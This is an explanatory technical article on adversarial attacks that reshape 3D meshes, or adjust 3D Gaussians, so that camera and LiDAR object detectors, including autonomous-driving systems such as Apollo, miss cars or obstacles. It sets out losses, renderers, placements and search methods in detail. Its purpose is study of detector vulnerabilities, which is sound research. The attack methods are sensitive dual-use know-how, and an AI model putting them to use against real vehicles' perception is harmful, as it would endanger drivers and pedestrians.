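# Hiding objects from object detectors by reshaping 3D meshes in the scene

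## What the attack does and the terms it needs

An object detector is a program that takes an image or a laser scan and returns a list of the objects in it, with a box around each. Self-driving cars rely on detectors to find other vehicles and pedestrians. Small changes to the shape of a 3D object in the scene can make a detector miss that object or a different one.

In *Realistic Adversarial Examples in 3D Meshes*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2018) placed the Stanford Bunny, a rabbit figure that graphics researchers have used as a test model since 1994, on a desk in a virtual room with a chair and a single directional light. YOLOv3, a widely used object detector at the time, labeled the desk as a table. The researchers then moved points on the rabbit's surface by amounts they describe as unnoticeable and produced a new image of the scene. YOLOv3 no longer detected the table, although they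 had not changed the desk.

The preprint dates from October 2018 and became *MeshAdv*, a paper at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2019. In the abstract, the team claimed it could "hide any target object within the scene from object detectors", but a few scenes with a rabbit are not enough evidence for a claim that broad.

In the desk scene, the desk is the *target object*, which the attacker wants the detector to miss. The rabbit is the *reshaped mesh*. The same rabbit before any change is the *pristine mesh*, and it serves as the control. A detector might miss the desk simply because something is standing on it, so the experiment has to show that the detector finds the desk with the pristine rabbit in place and misses it with the reshaped one.

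### Boxes, scores and overlap

YOLOv3 divides the image into a grid and predicts several candidate boxes, or *proposals*, in every cell. Each proposal consists of four coordinates, an objectness score (how likely the box is to contain an object) and a probability for each class, such as "chair" or "dog". Nearly all proposals surround nothing of interest, so the software discards those whose confidence falls below a threshold. It then removes duplicates with *non-maximum suppression*, which keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes other boxes of the same class that overlap it heavily, and repeats the process on the remaining boxes. The surviving boxes are the detector's output.

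The confidence threshold makes the attacker's job easier, because a small drop in confidence can remove an object from the output. With a threshold of 0.5, a drop from 0.55 to 0.45 is enough. Duplicate boxes make the job harder, because if the attacker lowers the score of only the best box around a car, another box takes its place. In *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020) therefore found they had to suppress every proposal that scored above 0.1 and overlapped the car at least slightly.

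Industrial systems can have more steps than this. In *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) attacked Apollo, the driving platform of the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo's detection model scores small cells of the scene instead of whole boxes. Apollo groups cells with an objectness above 0.5 into clusters. It keeps a cluster as a possible obstacle only if the average confidence exceeds 0.1 and the cluster holds more than three laser points.

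The standard measure of overlap between two boxes A and B is intersection over union:

IoU(A, B) = area of (A ∩ B) / area of (A ∪ B)

IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. For 3D boxes, researchers compute it from volume, or from area if they compare the boxes from above and ignore height. Suppose a car covers 4 by 2 metres of road and the detector draws a box of the right size one metre too far forward. The two boxes share 6 square metres and together cover 10, so the IoU is 0.6. Tu and colleagues report their main result at an IoU threshold of 0.7, so this detection would count as a miss even though the box covers three quarters of the car.

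### Meshes, renderers and adversarial examples

A *mesh* is a surface made of triangles. A computer stores it as a list of corner points, the *vertices*, with three coordinates each, and a list of triangles that records which vertices belong together. A separate list, the texture, stores the colour. A pure shape attack changes only the coordinates of the vertices, so the attacker may have few numbers to adjust. *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a sphere with 162 vertices and 320 triangles, which gives 486 coordinates to adjust. Tu and colleagues chose meshes because small cubes (voxels), another way to store a shape, need far more memory for the same detail, and because a program can calculate exactly where a ray of light meets a triangle.

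A *renderer* turns the mesh into sensor data. For a camera, Yang and colleagues write the process as

I = R(S; P, L)

where the image I depends on the mesh S, on the camera parameters P (its distance and its angles) and on the lights L. The renderer computes the brightness of each triangle from the direction in which the triangle faces, and then projects the visible triangles onto the picture. Moving a vertex tilts the triangles around it, and they turn lighter or darker. A *differentiable renderer* also computes how the picture would change if a vertex moved slightly.

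LiDAR sensors need a different kind of renderer. A LiDAR fires laser pulses in many directions and times their return, which gives the distance to the first surface each pulse hits. The result is a *point cloud*, a large set of points in space. To imitate the sensor, the renderer follows a ray along each laser direction and puts a point where the ray first meets a triangle. Cao and colleagues insert these points into a real scan of a road and delete the background points that the new object would block.

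An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a trained model gives a wrong answer. In the best-known cases, the attacker edits the pixels of an image directly. With a mesh, the attacker chooses vertex positions and the renderer determines the pixels, so most pixel patterns are out of reach. The constraint is just as strict for LiDAR, where every point has to lie on one of the sensor's beams. Tu and colleagues object to earlier attacks on point clouds because adding or moving points at will can produce a cloud that no sensor could record. The advantage of using a mesh is that a 3D printer could make the resulting object.

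"Very slightly" describes some of these attacks better than others. The altered rabbit still looks like a rabbit, but the objects that Tu and colleagues grow from a sphere do not have to resemble anything, as long as they stay within a maximum size and keep a fairly smooth surface.

### Where the reshaped mesh can be

The reshaped mesh can stand near the target object. *SABER* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) places one beside a vehicle, near a lower corner of the vehicle's box but not overlapping the box. Detectors that combine images from several car-mounted cameras into a bird's-eye view (BEV) of the surroundings then misplace or miss the vehicle.

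An attacker can also attach the mesh to the target object. Tu and colleagues place it on the roof of a car, like luggage, and the LiDAR detector misses the entire car.

The mesh can also be the target object itself. Cao and colleagues reshape an obstacle so that Apollo fails to detect it. *AdvMTO* (Cui, Tan and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with a traffic cone, but builds it from small flat discs instead of triangles. It changes the cone's colour and, for some detectors, its shape too.

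These arrangements look much the same in a formula, but a successful attack shows something different about the detector in each. If a change to a rabbit hides a desk, the detector's output for the desk depends on things that are not part of the desk. Li and colleagues draw this conclusion for driving and argue that their attack exposes an over-reliance on context. A mesh on a car's roof supports a narrower claim, that the detector can miss a car carrying an unfamiliar load. The scan still contains all of the car's own laser points, plus those of the load, and Tu and colleagues note that such loads are rare in training data. This failure would matter even without an attacker, because people carry canoes and furniture on their cars.

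An attack that changes the target's own mesh tests how far the object's shape can depart from normal before the detector misses it. The deformed object may, however, no longer be a fair example of its class. This problem does not arise when the target, such as a desk, is left unaltered.

The attacks also require different kinds of access. Li and colleagues call attacks that alter the target "invasive" and consider them impractical, since an attacker can rarely get at other people's vehicles and cannot modify every vehicle on the road. Their "non-invasive" attacker only has to leave an object nearby. The distinction between nearby and attached is not always clear. The rabbit rests on the desk and probably overlaps the desk's box in the image, which makes it a less demanding test of the influence of context than an object that stands some way off.

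Papers and summaries often don't distinguish between these placements. *RenderBender* (Hull, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks that use differentiable rendering, describes *MeshAdv* as perturbing vertices to attack classifiers and detectors such as YOLOv3, but doesn't mention which object's vertices move. A reader would assume they belong to the object that the model gets wrong, which is true of the classifier experiments but not of the rabbit scenes.

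Cheng and colleagues treat placement as an adjustable setting and argue that the core of the problem stays the same "regardless of the object's initial shape or placement". This claim is reasonable for the algorithm, but it does not extend to what a successful attack reveals about the detector. Li and colleagues present their work as the first non-invasive attack that is consistent in 3D. The rabbit was already a separate object in a 3D scene, so the novelty is keeping the attack effective across several cameras and successive frames.

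Other authors distinguish between these cases. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on LiDAR, separates an object that evades detection from an object on a car's roof that makes the car "invisible". Cui and colleagues likewise distinguish their aim, suppressing detection of the altered object, from that of *SABER*, which disrupts other vehicles.

### What the attacker knows and controls

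In a *white-box* attack, the attacker has the detector's weights and can calculate which changes to the input would lower a score. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs. Tu and colleagues use a genetic algorithm in this setting. They repeatedly score a population of candidate meshes on the detector, keep the best one, and recombine the others with some random changes. Cheng and colleagues calculate each change on a substitute detector and accept it only if it also lowers the loss on the target detector. Both methods need repeated access to the target detector's numerical scores, which are not available from a car on the road.

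The same distinction applies to the renderer. Yang and colleagues optimise the mesh with a simple differentiable renderer, then test it in Mitsuba, a photorealistic renderer through which they do not compute gradients. In the easier version of the test, the attacker knows the camera and lighting. In the harder version, which they call an unknown environment, the attacker estimates both from the finished picture and adds random variation to allow for errors. Only the camera and lighting are unknown in this version, and the attacker still has full access to the detector, the original mesh and its outline in the picture.

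Scene lighting matters little in an attack on LiDAR, because the sensor supplies its own light. The attacker instead needs the directions of the beams, which Cao and colleagues recover from a real scan.

Attackers also differ in how much they know about the scene. Tu and colleagues criticise the earlier work on Apollo for fitting its objects to a few specific frames, and they optimise a single object over all the cars in their training data. Cui and colleagues optimise one cone per detector over many positions. Li and colleagues also use a universal mesh in their experiments, but they place it beside a vehicle whose exact position comes from the dataset's annotations. All of these attackers act only through the object in the scene, without altering the detector's weights or tampering with the sensor.

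### Why study shape when most attacks change colour

Attacks that change an object's shape are less common than attacks that change its texture. Hull and colleagues' survey, revised in 2025, covers 28 works, 24 of which are attacks. It counts 15 works that manipulate texture, 7 that manipulate geometry, 5 that manipulate the pose of objects, 2 that manipulate illumination and 1 that manipulates the sensor. These counts add up to 30, so some works appear under more than one heading. They also include attacks on classifiers and other models, so they show where researchers have put their effort but are a poor guide to how many attacks on detectors exist.

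Hull and colleagues attribute the greater prevalence of texture attacks over shape attacks to history, since the first adversarial examples were flat images. Convenience is probably another reason. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) describes the usual procedure as printing a pattern and hanging it on the object, which is much less work than manufacturing a new shape.

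LiDAR is the clearest reason to study shape. The time a laser pulse takes to return hardly depends on the surface's colour, so a printed pattern that fools a camera may do nothing to a laser scan. Cao and colleagues conclude that the attacker can only manipulate geometry, though they concede that the sensor also records the strength of the reflection and that nobody yet knew how to adapt image attacks to it. Many vehicles carry both cameras and LiDAR, and a change of shape affects both at once. Cui and colleagues attack detectors that fuse camera and LiDAR data by first optimising an object's colours for the cameras and then changing its shape to affect both sensors.

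The case for changing shape is weaker against cameras alone, because texture sets the colour of pixels directly, while shape affects them only through shading and outline. Still, in classifier experiments by Yang and colleagues, changes of shape and changes of texture both succeeded in nearly all cases, and the shape attacks worked on models of a single uniform colour. The researchers also worried that someone could tamper with the meshes in public collections of 3D models, which are used to render training pictures for many vision systems.

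## How a change of shape changes what the detector sees

Changing an object's shape changes its shading and outline in the camera image. The attacker has to work out which pixel changes would lower the detection score, and then how to move the mesh's vertices to produce them.

### From vertex to pixel and back

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *MeshAdv*, break the rendering formula I = R(S; P, L) into steps. For each triangle, the renderer first finds the *normal*, an arrow of length 1 that points straight out of the surface. The normal and the lights determine the triangle's brightness s:

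s = a + Σ cₖ max(lₖ · n, 0)

Here a is the ambient light, which reaches every surface equally, cₖ is the colour of the k-th lamp, lₖ is the direction towards that lamp and n is the normal. The product lₖ · n is the cosine of the angle between them. The renderer multiplies the brightness by the triangle's own colour, and at each pixel it draws the triangle nearest to the camera. This shading models matt surfaces such as plaster, which look equally bright from every side.

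Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, give the rule for going backwards:

V ← V − γ · ∂C/∂I · ∂I/∂N · ∂N/∂V

V stands for the vertex positions, N for the normals, γ for the step size and C for the loss, which the attacker wants to lower, such as the detector's confidence in the target object. The factor ∂C/∂I measures how much the loss changes when a pixel gets slightly brighter. Software computes it with backpropagation, as in training a neural network, but doesn't change the network's weights. The factor ∂I/∂N measures how much a pixel changes when its triangle tilts, and ∂N/∂V measures how much the triangle tilts when one of its corners moves. The product of these three factors gives the direction in which moving each vertex raises the loss fastest. The attacker moves each vertex a small step in the opposite direction, renders the scene again and repeats. Liu and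 colleagues usually needed fewer than 10 steps, which took a few seconds. They attacked image classifiers, but the rule also works for a detector, because only ∂C/∂I depends on the attacked model.

In *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017) tried two ways of changing a scene to fool classifiers and models that answer questions about pictures. In one, they altered the pixels first, as in an ordinary adversarial attack, and then looked for a scene that would produce them. They found this almost impossible, because a change to one physical property alters many pixels at once, though they acknowledge that a stronger search method might have worked. In the other, they sent the gradient through the renderer. This worked, but it succeeded less often than editing pixels and needed more visible changes.

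Zeng and colleagues changed the normals directly, with a separate normal for each pixel. Xiao and colleagues object that this may produce implausible shapes. Normals that can each point in any direction need not fit together into one surface, whereas a mesh is still a surface after its vertices move, even if it is sometimes crumpled.

### A worked example of shading

Suppose a scene has one lamp and no ambient light, and a triangle facing the lamp directly has a brightness of 200 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. If the triangle is turned away from the lamp by an angle θ, its brightness is 200 cos θ. If it measures 10 mm from base to tip, an attacker can tilt it by 5 degrees by raising the tip about 0.9 mm and leaving the base in place.

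The effect of this tilt depends on the starting angle. Brightness falls from 173 to 164 between 30 and 35 degrees, and from 100 to 85 between 60 and 65 degrees. Between 0 and 5 degrees it falls only from 200 to 199, because the cosine is nearly flat around zero, so surfaces that face the lamp directly are of little use to the attacker. Those that face away are of no use, since the formula gives them none of the lamp's light, whatever their exact angle.

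Suppose the triangle covers 50 pixels, and the detector's confidence falls by 0.0002 for each unit that one of them darkens. Tilting the triangle from 30 to 35 degrees darkens each pixel by 9 units, which lowers the confidence by 50 × 9 × 0.0002 = 0.09. An object at 0.55 would drop to 0.46, below a threshold of 0.5. But the tilt darkens all 50 pixels together, so if the attacker needed half of them to lighten, the effects would cancel out.

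In a real mesh, several triangles share each vertex, so raising one vertex creates a small bump. The sides of the bump brighten where they turn towards the lamp and darken where they turn away.

The size of the triangles matters too. For small movements, the derivative that Liu and colleagues use for ∂N/∂V comes down to

tilt (in radians) ≈ d / h

where d is the distance that the corner moves at right angles to the triangle, and h is the triangle's height. Sliding a corner within the plane of the triangle does not tilt it. A triangle only 2 mm high tilts by 5 degrees when its tip rises by less than 0.2 mm, so on a fine mesh the attacker can change the shading with movements that are very hard to see. Both teams divide their meshes into smaller triangles before the attack. Liu and colleagues go above 10,000 vertices and give the larger number of adjustable positions as the reason.

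Xiao and colleagues mapped how far the vertices moved in their attacks on classifiers. The largest movements were in strongly curved regions close to the camera, such as edges. Their explanation is that moving a vertex there changes the normals, and therefore the shading, more than it would elsewhere.

The gradient is valid only for the camera and lighting that the attacker used to compute it. When Liu and colleagues optimised a shape for a single view, it fooled the classifier in only 0.6% of other views. Optimising for five views at once raised this to 3.6%. Xiao and colleagues had much higher success rates, but their test was easier because the new views were always close to views they had used for the optimisation. After they optimised for 15 views within a 15-degree range of camera angles, the attack succeeded in 79% of new views from the same range. The success rate dropped to 48% when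 they widened the range to 60 degrees.

### Why outlines break the gradient

The rule above accounts for shading but not for outlines. Suppose a dark rabbit with a brightness of 50 stands in front of a wall with a brightness of 200, and the renderer colours each pixel according to what lies at its centre. If the rabbit's edge moves right towards a wall pixel 3 pixels away, that pixel stays at 200 until the edge reaches its centre, then jumps to 50. The derivative of the pixel's brightness with respect to the edge's position is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist. The gradient therefore does not indicate that moving the edge further would darken the pixel.

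Liu and colleagues leave out the derivative for this effect and list it as future work. They argue that an infinitely small movement does not change which triangle a pixel shows. This holds for a renderer that samples one point per pixel, but leaving out the derivative means that their attack changes the outline only as a side effect of changing the shading.

Xiao and colleagues use the Neural Mesh Renderer, which Kato, Ushiku and Harada published in 2018. It draws the image in the usual way, but when calculating the gradient it replaces the jump in pixel value with a straight ramp. In the example, the pixel would change by −150 over a movement of 3 pixels, so the gradient is −50 per pixel of movement. The true effect of a small movement is zero, but the attacker can use this gradient to work out which way to move the edge. Liu and colleagues describe the method as a linear approximation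 that needs no training data but gives less accurate derivatives.

Xiao and colleagues also use outlines to estimate the camera position when it is unknown. They adjust the estimate until the object's silhouette matches the one in the given picture. A silhouette has no shading, so the gradient for this step comes entirely from the outline.

*Edge sampling*, which Li, Aittala, Durand and Lehtinen introduced in 2018, avoids the artificial ramp. It relies on the fact that a real camera pixel records the average light over a small area. If the rabbit covers 40% of a pixel, the average is 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 200 = 140. If the rabbit's edge advances by a tenth of a pixel, the average falls to 125. The average changes smoothly, so it has a true derivative. An ordinary ray tracer estimates the average from random points within the pixel but misses this derivative, because a tiny movement of the edge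 does not change the colour at any of the points. Edge sampling adds points along the edge and compares the brightness on its two sides. The same method works for the edges of shadows.

Mitsuba 3 is a differentiable successor to the photorealistic renderer in which Yang and colleagues tested their meshes. It can compute gradients with methods that account for moving outlines or with simpler ones that ignore them. An attacker who moves vertices needs the first kind to get the full gradient.

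### What simple renderers leave out

Xiao and colleagues' renderer ignores shadows and interreflection (light that bounces from one object onto another). Liu and colleagues' renderer also lacks shadows, because it follows light only from the source to a surface and then to the camera. Zeng and colleagues leave out interreflection and subsurface scattering (light that enters a material such as skin and comes out at a different place).

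A renderer without shadows or interreflection makes an attack on a neighbouring object easier to interpret. Reshaping a rabbit in such a renderer cannot change the light on the desk beneath it, so only the pixels that show the rabbit before or after the change can differ. If the detector then misses the desk, a new shadow cannot be the reason. In a real room, the rabbit's shadow would change with its shape, which could strengthen or weaken the attack.

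The omissions also make it harder to tell whether the shape or the renderer caused a classifier's mistakes. Xiao and colleagues raise this problem with Liu and colleagues' work, which used a custom renderer. A similar problem applies to Xiao and colleagues' own images, even though the Neural Mesh Renderer is a public tool. They partly address it by using only camera and lighting settings in which the classifiers recognised every pristine mesh. Testing the meshes in Mitsuba, which does compute shadows and interreflection, provides further evidence.

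Other teams also use one renderer for the attack and another for the test. Hull and colleagues explain in their survey *RenderBender* that differentiable renderers often lack simulation features. Researchers therefore turn to non-differentiable tools such as the driving simulator CARLA, which offer varied scenes and lighting.

### How a mesh becomes laser points

For LiDAR, the renderer has to calculate where each laser beam hits the mesh. Tu and colleagues take the beam angles of the Velodyne HDL-64E, the sensor that recorded their dataset, and select the beams that pass near the object. For each beam and triangle, they use a standard method, the Möller–Trumbore algorithm, to solve

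o + t d = (1 − u − w) v₀ + u v₁ + w v₂

The left side is a point on the beam, which starts at the sensor o and travels a distance t in the direction d. The right side is a point in the plane of the triangle with corners v₀, v₁ and v₂. The weights u and w measure how close the point is to the second and third corners, and the first corner has weight 1 − u − w. The three coordinates give three equations, which are enough to find t, u and w. The beam hits the triangle if t is positive and none of the three weights is negative.

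The distance t changes smoothly when a corner moves, so it has a gradient. Suppose a beam hits the centre of a triangle, where each corner has a weight of one third. If the attacker pushes one corner 3 cm further along the beam, the recorded point moves back by 1 cm.

A camera and a LiDAR respond to different aspects of the same change in shape. Raising the tip of a triangle by 0.9 mm can visibly darken the triangle in a photograph, but it moves the laser points by less than a millimetre. Attacks on LiDAR use larger movements. Tu and colleagues let vertices move by up to 3 cm even when they wanted the altered object to remain recognisable as a couch or a canoe.

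LiDAR has the same problem with outlines. When the edge of the mesh moves out of a beam's path, the beam continues to whatever is behind the mesh, and the point jumps to a new position. The equation gives no gradient for this jump.

### Why some detectors block the gradient

Even if the renderer is differentiable, the detector may not be. PIXOR, one of the LiDAR detectors that Tu and colleagues attacked, divides the space around the car into small cells. A cell has the value 1 if it contains at least one laser point and 0 otherwise. Moving a point within its cell changes nothing, but moving it into the next cell can flip the values. The gradient is zero almost everywhere, just as it is at an outline, so it never reaches the mesh.

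Tu and colleagues also trained a version of PIXOR in which the cells hold a density instead. Each nearby point adds

(1 − |Δx|)(1 − |Δy|)(1 − |Δz|)

to the cell, where Δx, Δy and Δz are its distances from the cell's centre. Measured in cell widths, a point that is off-centre by 0.3 in one direction adds 0.7 to its own cell and 0.3 to the neighbouring one. If it moves another 0.1 in that direction, it adds 0.6 and 0.4. Small movements now have small effects, and the gradient can pass through.

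The density version is a different detector with its own weights, so a successful attack on it does not prove that the original is vulnerable. Hull and colleagues report in *RenderBender* that Cao and colleagues, in their attack on Apollo, instead smoothed the features that had no usable gradient.

### Searching without a gradient

The genetic algorithm of Tu and colleagues avoids the problem because it needs only the detector's scores. It keeps a population of 16 meshes. The average loss over 100 detector runs, with the mesh placed in many different scenes, determines each mesh's fitness. Each generation keeps the best mesh unchanged and replaces the other 15. Each new mesh combines the parameters of two old ones, and fitter meshes are more likely to be chosen. Random changes start with a probability of 0.01, and the algorithm halves their probability and size if the fitness has not improved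 for 100 generations.

The renderer does not need to be differentiable either, but the method requires many detector runs. With 16 meshes and 100 runs for each, one generation takes up to 1,600 runs, so 100 generations without progress can take 160,000.

On the density version of PIXOR, where both methods are possible, Tu and colleagues found very little difference between the genetic algorithm and the gradient-based attack. This is reassuring for their other experiments, which had to use the genetic algorithm because some detectors block the gradient. But their mesh has only 162 vertices. Random changes are much less likely to find a good combination for the 10,000 vertices in Liu and colleagues' mesh, so the result probably does not carry over to finely detailed shapes.

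### Scenes made of Gaussians

Some newer scenes contain no triangles. *3D Gaussian splatting* represents a scene as many soft-edged blobs, called Gaussians, which software fits to photographs of a real place. Each Gaussian has a position, a size, a rotation, a transparency and colour coefficients that let its colour vary with viewing direction. Fitting the Gaussians to photographs already requires a differentiable renderer, so an attacker who has the scene file can use the renderer's gradients to attack a detector.

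*3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities* (Hull, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack called DAGGER, which requires the scene file and full access to the detector, but not the original photographs. DAGGER changes chosen properties of the scene's Gaussians step by step to increase the detector's error, scaling the total change back to a set limit whenever it goes over. It could alter any property, including position and size, which would change the object's shape. In the experiments, however, the researchers changed only the colours of the target object's Gaussians.

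The researchers tested DAGGER on Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions of the image and then classifies them. After 11 steps, the detector labeled a car as a person with more than 70% confidence. In other examples, it labeled the car as an elephant or a stop sign, and a stop sign as a television, a train or a bird. The researchers give no success rate over a larger set of scenes. The detector also still found the car but mislabeled it, so these results are not evidence that moving or resizing Gaussians can hide an object.

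The same paper describes a second attack, CLOAK, this one meant to make a car disappear. It changes the car's appearance but not its shape, by tampering with the photographs from which the scene is built so that the car looks like road surface from above. YOLOv8, a later version of the YOLO detector, missed the car in 78 of 80 overhead views. The viewing angle may explain some of these misses. In the team's later overhead tests, reported in *ComplicitSplat* (Hull, Yang and colleagues, 2025), YOLOv8 found the undisguised car in only 50 views, while the older YOLOv3 found it in 126.

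The closest equivalent to reshaping a mesh is MPAM-3DGS, a separate attack that changes the position, size and rotation of the Gaussians as well as their colour and transparency. Hull and colleagues report in *ComplicitSplat* that these changes can leave visible traces, such as jagged boundaries and misaligned Gaussians. They are criticising a competing method, not DAGGER, and they present their own as free of such traces. The problem is still plausible, because Gaussians can move independently, whereas neighbouring triangles in a mesh share vertices and have to move together.

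## What the attacker minimises, and what keeps the mesh plausible

Gradients and genetic search both need a single number that falls as the attack improves. Attackers who reshape meshes usually build that number from two parts:

total loss = disappearance loss + λ × shape penalty

The disappearance loss measures how confident the detector still is in the target object. The shape penalty measures how rough or distorted the mesh has become. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much the shape penalty counts relative to the disappearance loss, so a high λ gives a smoother mesh but leaves the detector more confident. If the attack has to work in more than one position, the attacker averages the total over many positions. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), which describes an attack on driving systems that combine cameras and LiDAR, averages over random rotations and shifts of the reshaped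 object.

### The highest score in the picture

Xiao and colleagues took their disappearance loss from an attack that changes colour. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, used posters and stickers to make YOLO v2, the predecessor of YOLOv3, miss a Stop sign. Their loss is

disappearance loss = max P(s, b, y), over all grid cells s and all boxes b

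where P is the probability that box b in cell s assigns to class y. YOLO v2 predicts 5 boxes in each of 361 cells, so the loss is the highest of 1,805 probabilities. Once the highest is below the detection threshold, all the others are too.

The label y is the class that the attacker wants to hide, in this case "Stop sign". In *MeshAdv*, Xiao and colleagues write this label as y′, which is easy to misread because in their attacks on classifiers y′ is the wrong class that they want the model to output. If y′ meant that in the detector formula, the attacker would be suppressing the label he wants to produce. For the desk scene, y′ therefore has to be "table", the class to hide.

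The formula applies to a class, not a particular object, so in a room with several chairs it lowers the score of whichever chair scores highest. In one scene, however, Xiao and colleagues aim to hide only the leftmost chair. To do this, an attacker has to take the maximum over only the boxes near that chair, a restriction the published formula leaves out.

P, as Eykholt and colleagues define it, also leaves out the objectness score. YOLO v2 discards a box if its objectness times its class probability is below a threshold. Objectness is at most 1, so pushing the class probability below that threshold is always enough. Sometimes it is unnecessary, because the box with the highest class probability can have almost no objectness, in which case the detector would have discarded it anyway.

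### Adding up the proposals

Tu and colleagues include every proposal with a confidence score s above 0.1 and an IoU above 0.1 with the car's true box:

disappearance loss = Σ −IoU × ln(1 − s)

The term −ln(1 − s) is close to zero for a low score and grows without limit as the score approaches 1. The IoU gives more weight to boxes that fit the car well. Suppose a detector produces three such proposals for one car:

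| Score | IoU | Contribution to the sum | Fall in the sum if this score drops by 0.01 | Fall in the maximum if this score drops by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.84 | 0.076 | 0.010 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.012 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.003 | 0 |

The sum is about 2.37, and more than three quarters of it comes from the box with a score of 0.9. At this step, lowering any of the three scores reduces the sum, but only lowering the highest reduces the maximum. Once that score falls below 0.6, the maximum depends on the next box instead. The sum remains most sensitive to the best-fitting box until that box's score reaches 0.36.

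In practice the difference is probably smaller than it appears in the table. Overlapping boxes depend on mostly the same pixels or laser points, so a change of shape that lowers one box's score will often lower the others.

The logarithm helps most when the detector is very confident. Detectors commonly convert a raw output into a score s between 0 and 1 with a *sigmoid*, an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat close to 1. At a score of 0.99, a small change in the raw output has 100 times as much effect on −ln(1 − s) as on s, so using s itself as the loss gives a much weaker gradient. Both teams use Adam, a standard optimisation method that scales its steps to the size of recent gradients, which partly makes up for the difference.

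Because each score term is multiplied by the IoU, the sum also falls when a box slides partly off the car, even if its score doesn't change. If the best box keeps its score of 0.9 while its IoU drops from 0.8 to 0.7, the sum falls by 0.23. Tu and colleagues target the scores because they consider missed detections the most serious error. But their genetic algorithm compares only total losses, so it favours changes that displace a box as well as changes that lower its score.

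### Why suppressing one box is not enough

If the attacker lowers only the top score in the example, the box with a score of 0.6 can take its place. The detector can also produce boxes that did not exist when the attack began. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, ran into this problem when they edited pixels to make Faster R-CNN mislabel objects. After the edit, the detector could propose different regions and still classify them correctly. They therefore attacked many more proposals at once. They raised the proposal stage's overlap threshold for deleting duplicates from 0.7 to 0.9, which increased the number of proposals per image from about 300 to about 3,000. Most boxes that the detector might plausibly propose were then only pixels away from one under attack. They kept the proposals whose score and IoU were both above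 0.1, a rule that Tu and colleagues later adopted.

The number of proposals may also explain why some detectors are harder to fool. PointRCNN, a LiDAR detector, proposes a box from every laser point, so a nearby car, which returns many points, gets many proposals. Tu and colleagues found that their attack on PointRCNN almost never worked close to the sensor and worked much better further away. They suspect that the attacker has too many boxes to suppress at short range.

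Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection*, divide Tu and colleagues' sum by the number of proposals with a score above 0.1. In the example this gives 2.37 / 3 = 0.79. Averaging stops cars with many proposals from dominating, but it can raise the loss even as the attack makes progress. If the weakest score falls from 0.3 to just above 0.1, the average drops to 0.77. If it then falls below 0.1, that proposal is excluded and the average of the other two is 1.15. The gradient does not reflect this jump, because it is calculated only from the proposals that remain. A genetic algorithm compares the losses themselves, so it would rank the new mesh as worse.

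Some detectors need a different loss because they don't produce competing boxes. Abdelfattah and colleagues also attack Frustum-PointNet, which first draws a box around a car in the camera image. It then takes the laser points in the wedge of space behind that box and always fits exactly one 3D box to them. The researchers therefore minimise the highest "car" score of any single laser point, again weighted by IoU. Apollo scores cells, so Cao and colleagues minimise the confidence of the cells inside the target object's box.

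### Two Laplacian losses

With a disappearance loss alone, each vertex would move in whatever direction lowers the detector's score, and the surface would soon crumple. Xiao and colleagues therefore penalise differences between the movements of neighbouring vertices:

shape penalty = Σᵢ Σ_q |Δvᵢ − Δv_q|²

Here Δvᵢ is the displacement of vertex i from its place in the pristine mesh, and q runs over the vertices that share an edge with it. If the whole mesh moves by one unit, all displacements are the same, so the penalty is zero. If one vertex moves by one unit while its six neighbours stay still, there are six differences of size 1. The formula counts each difference twice, once from each vertex, so the penalty is 12.

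Tu and colleagues use a formula that is also known as a Laplacian loss but measures something else:

shape penalty = Σᵢ |vᵢ − cᵢ|²

where vᵢ is the position of vertex i and cᵢ is the average position of its neighbours. Moving the whole mesh is free here too. The formula does not, however, refer to the pristine mesh at all. On a sphere, every vertex sticks out slightly beyond the centre of its neighbours, so even the untouched sphere has a penalty, which the attacker can lower by flattening or shrinking the mesh. Halving the mesh's size divides the penalty by four.

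Tu and colleagues' formula would penalise a rabbit's ears from the start, and the optimisation would tend to round them off. Xiao and colleagues' formula gives the unaltered rabbit, ears included, a penalty of zero. Each formula suits its task, since Tu and colleagues start from a sphere, which has no details to protect.

The two losses also differ in how they penalise narrow and wide bumps. On a flat mesh of equal triangles in which every vertex has six neighbours, raising one vertex by one unit gives a penalty of 12 under Xiao and colleagues' loss and 1.17 under Tu and colleagues'. The extra 0.17 arises because the raised vertex also shifts the averages for its six neighbours. Raising those neighbours by half a unit as well makes the bump twice as wide and half as steep. Xiao and colleagues' penalty is still 12, because the gentler slope extends over more edges. Tu and colleagues' penalty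 falls to 0.63, so their loss penalises a broad swelling less than a narrow spike of the same height.

Cao and colleagues keep Xiao and colleagues' penalty and add β Σ |Δvᵢ|², the sum of the squared displacements of all vertices, multiplied by a weight β. Shifting a whole mesh of 1,000 vertices by one unit then adds 1,000β to the penalty instead of nothing, which discourages the attacker from moving the object.

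Smoothness can also make an attack stronger. Eykholt and colleagues first limited the overall size of their colour changes and got pixelated patterns, which worked less well from a distance. They then penalised differences between neighbouring pixels (the *total variation*), and the smoother patterns worked from further away. Fine bumps in a mesh probably also become less effective with distance, because a camera with few pixels on the object blurs them together.

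### Limits on size and position

With only a penalty, the attacker will still accept a distortion that lowers the detector's confidence enough, so most teams add hard limits. Tu and colleagues keep each vertex of their roof object within 0.7 metres of the mesh's centre along the car's length and width, and within 0.5 metres vertically. The whole object may shift up to 0.1 metres horizontally but not at all vertically, because a vertical shift could make it sink into the car or hover above it, and neither Laplacian loss would penalise that.

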